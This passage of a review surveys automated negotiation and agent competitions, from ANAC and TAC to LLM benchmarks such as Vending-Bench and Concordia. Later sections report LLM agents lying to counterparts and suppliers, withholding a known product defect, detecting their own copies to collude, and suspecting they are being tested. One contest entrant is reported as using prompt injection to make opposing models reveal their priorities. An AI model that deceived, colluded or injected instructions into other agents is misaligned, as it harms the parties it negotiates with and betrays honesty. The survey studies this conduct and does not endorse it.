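In 2019 the agents also had to model their own side's preferences. The organisers reasoned that people can't tell an agent exactly what they want, so they gave each agent only a ranking of some possible deals and scored it with a hidden utility function. According to Aydoğan and colleagues, AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.757, and it too worked by counting frequencies. The top agents' scores suggest that they could infer most of what they needed to know from a partial ranking.

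### Meeting the same opponents again

An agent that exploits its opponent in a one-off negotiation risks no retaliation. In 2017 and 2018, ANAC's main league let agents meet repeatedly and remember earlier sessions. *ANAC 2018* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2019) describes the second of these contests, which drew 21 agents. They negotiated in groups of three, each group met five times, and every deal needed the consent of all three agents. Agents could look up their past agreements and how good past offers had been for them, and save their opponent models for the next session.

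The organisers expected that learning from past sessions would be difficult because an opponent might change its behaviour, making an old model misleading, or might retaliate in the next session after being exploited. Some agents still used past sessions. Beta One, which finished third, used them to adjust how selfish it was, so that it was stubborn with stubborn opponents and generous with generous ones. AgentHerb, which won a separate prize for the highest combined utility, used earlier acceptances and rejections to predict which offers its opponents would accept.

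But agents don't seem to have needed memory of earlier sessions to do well. AgreeableAgent2018, which won the prize for individual utility, is described as learning its opponents' preferences within the current session. Sontag, which came third for combined utility, simply conceded early. It had no opponent model and learned nothing between sessions.

The organisers then ran the three prizewinners in each category against one another. Among the winners for individual utility, AgreeableAgent2018 fell from first to last with 0.770, behind Meng Wan (0.805) and Beta One (0.788). More surprisingly, these three agents earned a higher total (2.36) than the three prizewinners for combined utility (2.22). The "social" agents had raised the total in a mixed field, but apparently weren't especially good at finding deals with each other.

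### Bargaining with people

ANAC's human-agent league started in 2017. Mell, Gratch and colleagues introduced its platform to other researchers in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League*. Agents could send prepared sentences, emojis and offers that covered only some of the issues, and the two sides did not have to take turns.

Aydoğan and colleagues report that in the first two years some strategies worked in the short term, but agents that got better deals tended to be less likeable. The organisers therefore changed the task for 2019 so that a good relationship had more chance to improve an agent's results. Each agent had three negotiations of up to seven minutes with the same person, and the two could gain more by trading concessions between the first negotiation and the third than within either one. If an agent was aggressive at first, the person might be unwilling to cooperate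 by the end. At least 25 people, paid according to their results, played against each agent and then rated how much they liked it.

The two best agents that year, Dona and Draft, changed how people had to communicate with them, so their success is weak evidence on whether likeability improves results. The 2026 league addressed the trade-off between profit and likeability more directly, with separate awards for individual advantage and for how people evaluated the agent (ANAC, *Human-Agent Negotiation*, 2026). An organiser who publishes both scores doesn't have to decide how many points of profit likeability is worth.

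### Did negotiating beat silence in Diplomacy?

The Diplomacy league was an unusually direct test of whether negotiation helps. Every entrant built its negotiator on top of D-Brane, a program that plays without negotiating, so entrants differed from D-Brane mainly in the deals they made.

In the first round of 2019, four copies of an entrant played against three copies of D-Brane. D-Brane scored 15.15, more than any of the five entrants, whose scores ranged from 14.75 for Saitama to 14.47 for BackstabAgent. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that many of the deals were harmful. They also note that most agents proposed deals only for the current turn. In Diplomacy, two players can rarely both benefit at once, so one usually has to help first and wait for the other to return the favour.

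The first round is weaker evidence than it looks because Oslo A had a bug. Its code for accepting or answering other players' proposals didn't work, so four copies of Oslo A made no deals and should have played much like D-Brane. They scored 14.62, about as far behind D-Brane as the agents that did negotiate. Some of the gap must therefore have come from chance or from the set-up.

Oslo A beat D-Brane in the second round, where it played against the other entrants. It used D-Brane to choose the moves it would make without any agreements, then asked the other players to support those moves. Such a deal can't make the agent worse off, since it receives help and promises nothing in return. On this evidence, negotiating could beat not negotiating, but only for an agent that asked for favours, and only while others were willing to grant them.

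### Points for deception

All these agents had some reason to hide what they wanted. ANAC's 2026 negotiation league made such concealment part of the score to study both deception and defences against it.

The rules give the example of a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If they bargain openly, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, and they might split the apples. But if Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can "give up" the bananas in exchange for all the cherries and apples, and Bart thinks he has done well. With invented values for Anna of 0.5 for the cherries, 0.35 for the apples and 0.15 for the bananas, the lie raises her utility from 0.675 to 0.85.

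ANL agents exchange only offers, so they can deceive an opponent only through what they ask for, for example by insisting on an issue that matters little to them. This would mislead a frequency model, but the opponent may accept any of these offers, so an agent can bluff only with deals it would be willing to take.

**How the score works.** During the negotiation each agent estimates its opponent's utility function. Afterwards the organisers compare the estimate with the real function using Kendall's rank correlation, *d*. This takes every pair of possible deals and checks whether the estimate puts them in the right order. Leaving ties aside,

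*d* = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs.

A perfect estimate has *d* = 1, random guessing gives about 0, and an exactly reversed estimate gives −1. The organisers then rescale it to

τ = ½ × (1 + *d*),

which, again leaving ties aside, is just the share of pairs in the right order. ANAC describes τ as a distance, although a higher value means a closer estimate. Agent A's final score is

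(utility of the deal − reservation value) ÷ (highest possible utility − reservation value) + τ(A) ÷ (τ(A) + τ(B)).

The first part measures how good the deal is for A. The second is A's share of one extra point.

Suppose A's estimate of B has a rank correlation of 0.6, and B's estimate of A has one of −0.2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.4, so A gets 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.67 of the extra point and B gets 0.33. Suppose also that A's reservation value is 0.4, its best possible deal is worth 1, and the actual deal is worth 0.7. The first part of A's score is then (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, and its total is 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17.

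A can increase its share by understanding B better or by misleading B more, but equal changes in τ don't raise its share equally. In the example, improving its own τ from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise A's share from 0.67 to 0.69, while lowering B's from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise it to 0.73. B would gain more from improving its own τ by 0.1 than from lowering A's by the same amount. The agent that already reads its opponent better therefore has more to gain from deception than from improving its own estimate.

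The formula also roughly distinguishes hiding from misleading. If an agent reveals nothing, its opponent has to guess and scores a τ of about 0.5. To push τ clearly below that, the agent has to make the opponent believe something false. Hiding has a limited effect, since an opponent that guesses at random still gets a third of the point against an agent whose own estimate is perfect.

The formula splits one point between the two agents. An agent with no opponent model gets none of it, and its opponent gets all of it with any estimate that isn't completely reversed. The full point is worth as much as the best possible deal. As written, the formula also splits the point when talks fail, so an agent with a good model has less to lose by refusing to concede.

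Deception does harm that this part of the score doesn't measure. The two agents split a fixed extra point, so if they deceive equally well, each still gets half. But both then have false ideas of what the other wants, which makes it harder to find a deal that suits both. The first part of the score reflects that loss only through the deal they reached, and it doesn't show what two honest agents would have agreed to.

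ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) lists the organisers' default agent first in a small practice tournament in March, with 5,155 points, ahead of a Boulware agent with 4,686 and a linear one with 4,511. In May the Boulware agent led the default agent by 5,075 to 4,862. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) also gives the spread of their scores. At least a quarter of the Boulware agent's negotiations earned it nothing and at least another quarter earned the maximum of 10,000, whereas the middle half of the default agent's scores ran from 2,600 to 7,097. With 280 negotiations each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 320, so the lead of 213 could easily be luck.

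By the end of the season, teams had built agents for the task, and the results were very different. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) shows the final leaderboard, based on 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios.

ChangAgent came first with 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. The default agent had dropped to last place, with 1,245. The scenarios had also changed, but the drop is what one would expect if entrants had learned to exploit an agent whose code they all had. Each of the top agents took part in about 1,280 negotiations. If their scores varied as much as those in May, each average has a standard error of roughly 75 to 130 points, so the 62-point gap between the first two is weak evidence that ChangAgent was better.

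The final ranking came from a separate official competition, which the organisers ran with 32 eligible teams. They announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. Snake was not among the 32, apparently because its name broke the naming rules. The leaderboard adds the two parts of the score together, so ChangAgent may have led by making good deals, reading its opponents well, or fooling them.

### A contest between prompts

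*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants wrote prompts for a language model instead of programming a strategy. The resulting agents bargained with each other in ordinary language. The organisers ran well over 100,000 negotiations in several scenarios and assessed whether the agents reached a deal, how much value they created and claimed, and how their counterparts rated the negotiation.

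Warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. In the transcripts, gratitude, positive language and questions were correlated with reaching a deal, while long conversations were correlated with failing to reach one. These correlations may have other explanations. People who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways, and a conversation may be long because the two sides are far apart, which also makes a deal less likely.

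This is consistent with the early ANAC results, in which tough agents won. Warmth is separate from concession rate, so an agent can thank its opponent in every message and still give up almost nothing. ANAC's early agents had no way to be polite, so those contests couldn't test whether politeness would have helped them.

Some entrants used prompt injection, writing messages that the opposing model treats as instructions rather than as statements from the other side. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas explains that his agent, which took first place for value claimed, used an injection to get opponents to reveal their priorities. It also answered weak offers with a question that put the problem back to the other side, a tactic from a book on negotiation. Pungas works for Pactum, which sells negotiation software, so he has an interest in showing that simple language-model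 agents are vulnerable. Still, his win makes the value-claimed ranking harder to interpret. Negotiators normally try to get a counterpart to reveal its priorities, but an agent that does this by injection exploits a software weakness and might do much worse against a model that ignores such messages.

### Do language models that understand more get better deals?

An agent that knows what its counterpart wants should be able to make better offers. Studies from 2026 suggest that language models often lack some of the skills needed to do this, and that a model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

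*PieArena* (2026) had models negotiate with each other in three realistic scenarios and profiled their behaviour. Several models, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had middling results despite being very bad at the arithmetic (Gemini's accuracy was 12 per cent). Lying was more closely related to success. A model that lied more than its opponent tended to get a larger share, by about 3.2 percentage points for each unit of difference in their lie rates. Other language models judged what counted as a lie without knowing whose messages they were reading, and the researchers checked these judgements against human ones. The models also differed in many other ways, so the lies may not have caused the gains.

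*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) tested sellers that knew their product had a transmission fault. All the models used as sellers withheld this information when it threatened their goal. Another, usually smaller model monitored them and flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models involved. One negotiation can contain several deceptions, so the lowest figure, 83, may have come from far fewer than 83 negotiations. It therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that even the most honest agent is likely to deceive at least once in a typical negotiation. Differences in ability between buyer and seller changed the outcomes, but larger models did not simply deceive more.

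Language models can still lose to simpler programs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) entered them in a tournament with rule-based, search, optimisation and learned negotiators, in a market where goods were scarce. The language models lost to the two strongest of the other programs in the large majority of comparisons. The paper cites as the closest earlier result one from classic games, where a language model that chose its moves directly usually lost to a program that used an explicit model and search. Perhaps language models understand the situation well enough but are poor at working out what to offer.

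ANAC's deception score could help to test this because it measures how accurately an agent infers its opponent's preferences separately from how good a deal it gets. Researchers could run language models under the same rules and publish both scores to see whether the models that infer preferences most accurately also get the best deals. They could then give every model its opponent's true preferences and run the negotiations again. If a model still bargained badly, understanding its opponent was not its main problem.

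## Did the agents improve, and did their skill carry over to new conditions?

TAC's organisers repeated the travel game partly to see whether trading agents would improve from year to year. Scores alone don't show whether they did. The eight finalists of 2001 averaged about 3,350 points a game and those of 2002 about 3,230, but Wellman and colleagues concluded that the 2002 agents were on the whole more competent.

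Improvements in the agents can raise or lower their scores. If agents waste fewer flights or make better use of their event tickets, their total score goes up. If they get better at competing for the same hotel rooms, they may only drive up prices and pass their gains on to the hotels. High bidding in 2000 was an extreme case, and it left many agents with negative scores. *Multiagent Competitions and Research* (Stone, 2003) reports that 14 per cent of the agents bid this way in the qualifying round and 58 per cent did so by the finals.

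### Keeping an old agent in the field

Organisers can measure progress more directly by keeping one agent, called a calibrating agent, unchanged from one round or year to the next. Contests between theorem provers (programs that search for mathematical proofs) already did this, as the best systems of one year typically entered again the next year alongside their improved versions. Unlike the difficulty of proving a theorem, though, a trading agent's score still depends on which other agents compete.

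The 2001 TAC seeding round included two calibrating agents, one of which was ATTac-2000, the previous year's winner. ATTac-2000 ranked 13th of 19 with a score of 2,412, while the leader, SouthamptonTAC, scored 3,164. The new agent from ATTac-2000's team scored 2,686.

The rules had also changed, so some of the 752-point gap probably reflects ATTac-2000 playing a game it wasn't designed for. Hotel auctions now closed one at a time, and air fares tended to rise. Wellman and colleagues adapted the agent by editing a single line, so that it placed all its bids before the first hotel auction closed instead of in the last minute.

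The other calibrating agent was a simple buyer that the organisers supplied for test games. Neither it nor the rules changed during the qualifying and seeding rounds, and its standing fell substantially as teams worked on their agents. This is better evidence of progress, although some of the fall may have come from weaker entrants dropping out. The simple buyer still finished the seeding round ahead of four entries.

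In 2002 the organisers added no calibrating agents, but the top two agents of 2001 returned almost unchanged. One of them, livingagents, averaged 3,181 in the final after a bug made it miss two games. Without those games it would have averaged 3,393, enough for second place. That adjusted average is 277 points below its 2001 score, for nearly the same rank. The other, ATTac, led the seeding round but went out in the semifinals. It may have had technical trouble after a change of computers, or the preliminary-round prices it had learned from may have been a poor guide to later ones. Wellman and colleagues suspect that its rivals had also improved.

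One suggested reason livingagents held up better is that it benefits when its rivals keep hotel prices down, which better rivals do more effectively. An evaluator who calibrated only against livingagents would therefore have seen less progress than one who used only ATTac.

The default agent in ANAC's 2026 negotiation league served a similar purpose. It fell from first place in a March practice tournament to last on the closing leaderboard, although the scenarios and the field had both changed. The top score alone would have shown no progress, since it was 5,155 in March and 5,154 at the end. But entrants could have learned to exploit the default agent without becoming better negotiators in general.

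### How much of the possible value did the agents capture?

A second way to look for progress is to measure all the agents in a game together. Wellman and colleagues had a central program, which knew the preferences of all 64 clients, find the best possible way to share out the rooms and tickets. They then calculated

market efficiency = value the agents achieved ÷ best possible value,

where value means the clients' total utility minus the cost of their flights. Payments for hotels and tickets don't count, because they only move money between the buyers and sellers. In the 2002 final, the best possible value averaged 609 points per client, and the agents achieved 542, or about 89 per cent.

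| Round | Games | Efficiency of the whole market | Efficiency of ticket trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 qualifying | 390 | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| 2002 seeding | 1,045 | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| 2002 semifinals | 28 | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| 2002 final | 32 | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| 2001 final | 24 | 85.7% | 85.5% |

The rise from 67 to 89 per cent overstates how much individual agents improved during the tournament, because the weakest ones left before it ended. Comparing the two finals is fairer, since the weakest agents had already left both fields. Efficiency rose from 85.7 per cent in the first final to 89.1 per cent in the second, a statistically significant difference. Ticket trading did not become more efficient, so the gain seems to have come from flights and hotels, where the entrants said they had focused their efforts.

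The finalists would have achieved more, however, by dividing the goods equally. If each agent receives two rooms in each hotel for every night and one ticket for each event on each day, then makes the best use of them for its own clients, the result is 95.2 per cent of the best possible value. The finalists did beat the 85.4 per cent achieved when agents share only the rooms equally and keep the tickets they started with.

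Equal division works well partly because all the agents draw their clients from the same distribution, so one agent rarely needs many more rooms than another. It also removes uncertainty, since an agent that knows it has four rooms a night can plan eight short trips around them. In the auctions, agents may together buy flights for longer trips than the available rooms allow, so some of the flights are wasted. An agent that buys spare rooms as a precaution may also take them from clients who need them.

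Some of the shortfall comes from the agents' goals and the way it was measured, rather than from a lack of skill. Each finalist was trying to raise its own profit, and none could impose an equal division on the others. Wellman and colleagues point out that agents designed to maximise the total could bid in a way that divides everything equally. The central program also bought all its flights at their opening prices, so the measure counts any later price rise as a loss, even when an agent had good reason to wait and see what hotels would cost.

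### Higher profits, lower efficiency

Wellman and colleagues tested how far an agent's own success can diverge from the efficiency of the market. Their agent Walverine used bid shading, which means offering less for a room than it is worth to the bidder. For example, if a room would add $150 to its score, Walverine might offer only $100, risking the loss of the room for a chance at a lower price. The researchers made a second version that always offered the full value, and filled all eight places in the game with different mixtures of the two.

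| Field | Average payoff per agent | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All eight agents shade | 3,339 | 88.5% |
| No agent shades | 3,155 | 89.4% |
| Each agent shades with probability 0.11 | 3,209 | 89.2% |

Shading raised each agent's payoff by 184 points and lowered efficiency by 0.9 percentage points. Efficiency fell because agents do not all reduce their bids by the same proportion, so a room may go to a client who values it less than another client does.

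Most of the agents' gain came from the hotels. Eight agents gained 184 points each, or about 1,470 a game. The best possible value is roughly 64 × 609 ≈ 39,000 points a game, so the 0.9 per cent loss in value was about 350 points. The hotels must have lost the sum of the two, around 1,820 points. A tournament that ranks agents by profit rewards them for gaining at the hotels' expense, even though the clients' trips get slightly worse overall.

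The last row of the table is an equilibrium of the game with these two strategies. When many rivals shade, an agent does better by bidding the full value, because prices are low and it is more likely to get the rooms it wants. If all the agents started out shading and kept switching to full-value bids until they reached this equilibrium, their average payoff would fall by 130 points while efficiency rose. Scores also fell and efficiency rose between the 2001 and 2002 finals, though there is no direct evidence that less shading was the cause. The researchers also found an equilibrium in which five agents shade and three do not, so agents that improve one at a time may not end up mostly bidding full value.

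### Beating last year's winner

SCML has a longer record of progress. Aydoğan and colleagues report that from 2020 every finalist could outperform the previous year's winner, but that this began to change in 2025. In that year's OneShot track, the 2024 winner scored highest, though by a margin too small to mean much. In the Standard track, ANAC lists the 2024 winner, PenguinAgent, at 0.992. The new winner, AS0, scored 1.009, but the next two agents scored below PenguinAgent, at 0.960 and 0.937.

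The top OneShot agents score close together, perhaps because entrants are approaching the best that anyone can do in this game. ANAC (2025) lists the 2024 winner third in a practice tournament that June, only 0.3 per cent behind the leader. ANAC reports that Rchan, a joint winner in 2025, was less than 1 per cent behind the top score in a 2026 leaderboard run, although its designer may have updated it by then.

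But the rules also stayed the same in 2025. The organisers had cut the range of prices in 2023 and replaced the consequences of broken contracts with a simple penalty in 2024. In those years, earlier winners had to play under rules their designers had not prepared for, which must have made them easier to beat and may partly explain the run of improvements up to 2024. However, the 2025 entrants had the previous winners' code and reports, and most still failed to beat them, which makes a ceiling on performance more plausible.

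Progress is easier to measure in the simulation league of RoboCup, an annual robot soccer championship. Both teams in a match are software, and the organisers left the simulator almost unchanged from 2010 to 2015. In *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt had the top four teams from each of those six years play each other on one version of the simulator, in more than 17,000 matches overall.

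Each year's teams took more points than the teams of any earlier year when they played each other, but progress was slowing. The 2015 teams won only 50.3 per cent of the points in their matches against the 2014 teams. The average number of goals a year's teams scored against teams from other years more than tripled between 2003 and 2007, in an earlier stable period, but rose by 78 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Gabel and colleagues note that the teams started the second period at a higher level, which left less room for improvement. Individual teams did not always follow the upward trend. The 2011 champion took 67 per cent of the available points across the whole experiment, compared with 59 per cent for the 2012 champion.

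This is stronger evidence than a series of annual rankings, but newer teams still have an advantage that isn't purely a matter of skill, because their designers can study the older teams. It would be fairer to test both against opponents that neither had been able to study.

### Changing the field or the conditions

An agent that has clearly improved may have done so only under the tournament's own conditions. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us*, tested how much the results of TAC's first market design contest depended on its set-up. Entrants ran competing exchanges, and there was time for only two games of about eight hours each. Technical problems and penalties for invalid fees kept some exchanges out of parts of those games.

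The researchers first ran ten games with the same set-up and eight of the entries. The champion, IAMwildCAT, again came first, with 240 points, and PSUCAT again came second, with 209. Some results changed when the researchers had the exchanges compete in pairs. PSUCAT had finished ahead of jackaroo in the contest and in the ten new games, but lost to it one-on-one by 0.55 to 0.70. PersianCat had come sixth in the contest and scored 129 in the new games, but it beat IAMwildCAT by 0.62 to 0.61.

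PersianCat's fees may explain this. If a trade went through at a better price than the trader had asked for, PersianCat kept the entire difference. Traders who could make profitable deals soon left when they had seven other exchanges to choose from, but they had only one alternative when PersianCat faced a single rival. PersianCat later won the 2008 contest and jackaroo won in 2009, although Niu and colleagues couldn't tell how much the designers had changed the two agents in the meantime.

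The traders also matter. In the reruns, which used the same set-up as the 2007 final, 360 of the 400 traders followed one of two strategies. An exchange that does well with this population might do worse with another. *How specialised are specialists?* (Robinson, McBurney and Yao, 2010) tested entries from 2008 and 2009 in various trading environments and found that an exchange's performance could depend on both the traders' strategies and the other exchanges. A designer who wants to use the winning exchange elsewhere would need to test it with the traders likely to use it.

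RoboCup provides evidence on a larger scale. *Performance Competitions as Research Infrastructure* (2003) reports on three years of experiments that researchers ran with 30 teams from the largest league, separately from the championship. The experiments tested robustness, or how well a team copes when its conditions change. The better-performing teams tended to be less robust. Many teams had become so specialised that they couldn't handle changes that should have helped them.

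Teams also improved more in performance than in robustness from one year to the next, even though the organisers had made robustness an official challenge. This is understandable, because preparing for conditions that don't appear in the championship doesn't help a team win it. Organisers who want robust agents probably have to vary the conditions in the tournament itself, as ANAC did when it gave its 2011 finalists new scenarios.

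### Do competitions help research?

Stone, who had organised and won such competitions, lists their benefits and hazards. One benefit is that the wish to win inspires new ideas. Another is that a deadline forces teams to build a complete agent instead of perfecting one part. Sharing a platform lets teams compare methods easily, and solutions keep improving because each team has to outdo the previous champion. Competitions also attract students to research.

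After a competition, researchers can test their own agents against ones that other people made a serious effort to build, which are better opponents than weak ones of their own. They can also study how a whole economy of such agents behaves, which is hard to do with financial firms' agents because the firms keep them secret. Competitions also encourage flexible software, because an agent has to run outside its designers' laboratory and keep working after small rule changes.

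Stone also lists six hazards:

- Teams may care only about winning and keep their methods secret, especially if there is prize money. TAC and RoboCup offered none at the time. ANAC does, with €2,500 in 2025, but it also publishes every agent's code.
- Entrants may win by mastering details of the game that have no use elsewhere.
- Costs can escalate, mainly in robot contests, until universities can no longer afford to enter.
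- Newcomers may be unable to catch up with experienced teams. Organisers can help by changing the rules a little each year, and teams can help by sharing code.
- Very precise rules invite people to look for loopholes in the details. Stone prefers a general ban on unsporting behaviour, even though it can lead to heated arguments.
- Observers may conclude that every technique in the winning agent is better than the techniques in the losing one. Stone's own teams did not treat their victories as evidence for particular methods and ran controlled experiments instead.

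Stone concludes that the benefits outweigh the hazards, but some items on the list conflict. Changing the rules helps newcomers, but continual improvement and any attempt to measure it both depend on keeping the rules much the same. The RoboCup experiments also cast doubt on how much flexibility a competition encourages. Having to run on unfamiliar computers may make the software more adaptable but not the strategy.

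Stone expected game-specific tricks to matter less as a competition was repeated. A team may win the first year by mastering the game's details, but once the others catch up, more general skills should decide the result. TAC seemed to fit this pattern, because by 2001 matching goods to clients no longer separated the agents.

### Why simple rules won the supply-chain league

SCML fits the pattern less well. Aydoğan and colleagues report that in 2025, for the second year running, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb specific to the game more than on complex models of their opponents. AS0, for example, based the lowest price it would accept on what a product would cost to make and store. Of the three joint winners in OneShot, CostAverseAgent also concentrated on avoiding losses, while AlmostEqualAgent tried to reach agreements quickly by sharing the gains.

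The organisers' explanation is that caution and cost control often work better than complex opponent models when an agent has many negotiations open at once in a volatile market. OneShot's rules probably make opponent models even less useful. An agent has only two prices to choose from, so it gains little by working out how far a partner would move. And because outside contracts change daily, the quantity a factory wanted yesterday may be a poor guide to what it needs today.

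More elaborate methods won ANAC's other league in 2025, the negotiation league, where an agent bargained with several opponents in turn and was scored on the combination of deals it made. A job hunter, for example, would negotiate with several employers and keep only the best offer. An agent had to judge how good its later deals might be before it accepted an early one. RUFL and SAC Agent shared first place with 0.399 points each. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals and weighted them by probability, while SAC Agent used reinforcement learning to decide how fast to concede. Simple rules therefore seem to suit SCML in particular, not automated negotiation as a whole.

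The results may also depend on who entered. Two Japanese institutions supplied 15 of the 19 agents that ANAC lists as participants in SCML 2025, and all the prizewinners. Their teams may have learned from each other or from the same published agents. If few experienced teams tried complex opponent models, we can learn little from the results about how well such models could do.

The winners differed from their rivals in many other ways, so crediting their success to simplicity risks the last error on Stone's list. Because ANAC publishes the code, a researcher could add an opponent model to AS0, change nothing else, and run both versions against the 2025 field. Repeating the test with a wider range of prices would show whether opponent models help more when there is more to bargain over.

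## How are language-model agents tested in strategic games today?

TAC and ANAC depended on research groups that spent months building agents. To test language models in a strategic game, an evaluator can connect a few existing models to it and give them all the same instructions. New evaluations are therefore quick to set up, and several appeared in 2025 and 2026.

These tests differ most in who the other players are. In the Concordia contest, the tested model meets partners that its designers have never seen. In Vending-Bench Arena it competes with other leading models, in Cattle Trade with a mixture of models and hand-written programs, and in Bazaar with three fixed programs. TradeWar differs more in its scoring, which measures what a deal achieves after the parties sign it.

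### Cooperating with strangers

An agent that cooperates well with familiar partners may fail with anyone else. Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark by Joel Leibo and colleagues, tests for this in agents that learn by trial and error. It separates a game into a substrate (the rules and setting) and a background population (the other players). Evaluators prepare these players in advance, and the tested agent has not encountered them before. Evaluators can change either part to see whether the agent still copes.

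The organisers of the Concordia contest applied this method to language models in late 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes two ways they mixed the players. In resident mode, most players are copies of the tested agent and a few come from the background population. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority.

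Suppose a strike succeeds if four of five workers join it. In resident mode, four copies of the agent work alongside one stranger, so the strike happens only if the copies start it. In visitor mode, a single copy works with four strangers and has to notice what they are doing. An agent that always follows the majority could do well as a visitor but fail as a resident, because its copies would all wait for each other.

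Entrants wrote code around a language model, for example to manage its memory or to make it consider other players' goals before it acted. Everyone had to use the same small model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so that richer teams could not gain an advantage by paying for a better one. The agents talked and acted in plain text in five settings, which included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. One language model determined the results of their actions, and another turned the outcomes into scores.

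For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents of 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios, with new settings and new background players. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that the entrants had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. Without the held-out test, the organisers might have mistaken this tuning for skill at cooperation.

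The five best agents and the baseline then played each other. The table gives their Elo ratings in both rounds, with their ranks in brackets.

| Agent | Held-out scenarios (26 agents) | Final (6 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| loss_aversion | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
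| Baseline | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |

The leader of the first round finished last in the final, behind the baseline. The first round had hardly separated the top five, since a lead of 26 Elo points means an expected score of only 0.54. The final separated them more clearly, but they played with different partners. Rankings also depended on the method used. Voting-based methods put megamind fourth in the final, and cgcal's place in the first round ranged from second to thirteenth across five methods.

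Some entrants used their knowledge of the two modes. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategy depending on whether potential colluders seemed to be present. This resembles the Southampton team's code words, although each Concordia team could enter only one agent. An agent that raises its resident-mode score this way has not learned to cooperate with strangers, so evaluators should probably report the two modes separately. The tactic did not bring either agent a high rank here, as they finished 20th and 23rd.

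The design is more useful than the results, because Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text and is far weaker than the models of 2026. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models cooperate.

### Selling drinks next to other models

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) began as a test for one model at a time. Each model ran a simulated vending machine over a long period, and results differed greatly between runs of the same model. Even models that usually made a profit had runs that went wrong, for instance because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

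*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can running a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. In the Arena version, competing models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

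Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models released by September 2026. Each model played alone six times, and then all three played together in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

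Competition lowered every model's balance, by 27 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, 25 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 12 per cent for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol led both the solo runs and the Arena, but Grok was $1,302 ahead of Opus in the solo runs and $164 behind it in the Arena, so the results only partly support Andon Labs's statement that the two match. The $164 gap means very little in four games, because most of the margins of error that Andon Labs gives for the top ten models on the solo leaderboard are above $1,000, even for averages of five runs.

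GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. If three competitors were equally good, the chance that a particular one would win at least three of four games is

4 × (⅓)³ × ⅔ + (⅓)⁴ = 1/9,

so the chance that one of them would do so is a third. The number of wins is therefore weak evidence by itself. The size of GPT-6 Sol's lead and its solo results make a better case that it was the strongest of the three.

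More games would help, but they are expensive. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, the leader of the solo ranking. TAC's organisers could run hundreds of games for little more than the cost of the computers.

The balance also doesn't show how a model earned its money. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35 and had asked for $1.00 without success. The new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs describes the lies in its post but does not adjust the scores for them.

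Because the benchmark is public, a model may already know how it works. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a Chinese news item from November 2026, relays Andon Labs' account of a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. This doesn't seem to have helped much. Fable 5.2 suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of a test, placed only small orders, and ranked twelfth.

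### Can simple programs beat language models?

A ranking of language models shows which one is best, but they might all be playing badly. One way to check is to add simple programs to the field, as TAC's organisers did with their simple buyer. In *CATTLE TRADE*, Müller and Müller (2026) entered seven language models and three hand-written programs in a card game that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing.

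The game is an adaptation of Kuhhandel, a German card game from 1985. Four players collect sets of four identical animals, called quartets, from a deck of 40 cards. The values range from 10 points for a chicken quartet to 1,000 for a horse quartet, and

score = total value of completed quartets × number of completed quartets.

A player with pig, goat and sheep quartets has (650 + 350 + 250) × 3 = 3,750 points. Adding a dog quartet, worth only 160, would raise the score to 1,410 × 4 = 5,640. A good player may therefore pay far more than the listed value for the last dog. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash overpaid in this way to complete a fourth quartet and gained about 1,800 points.

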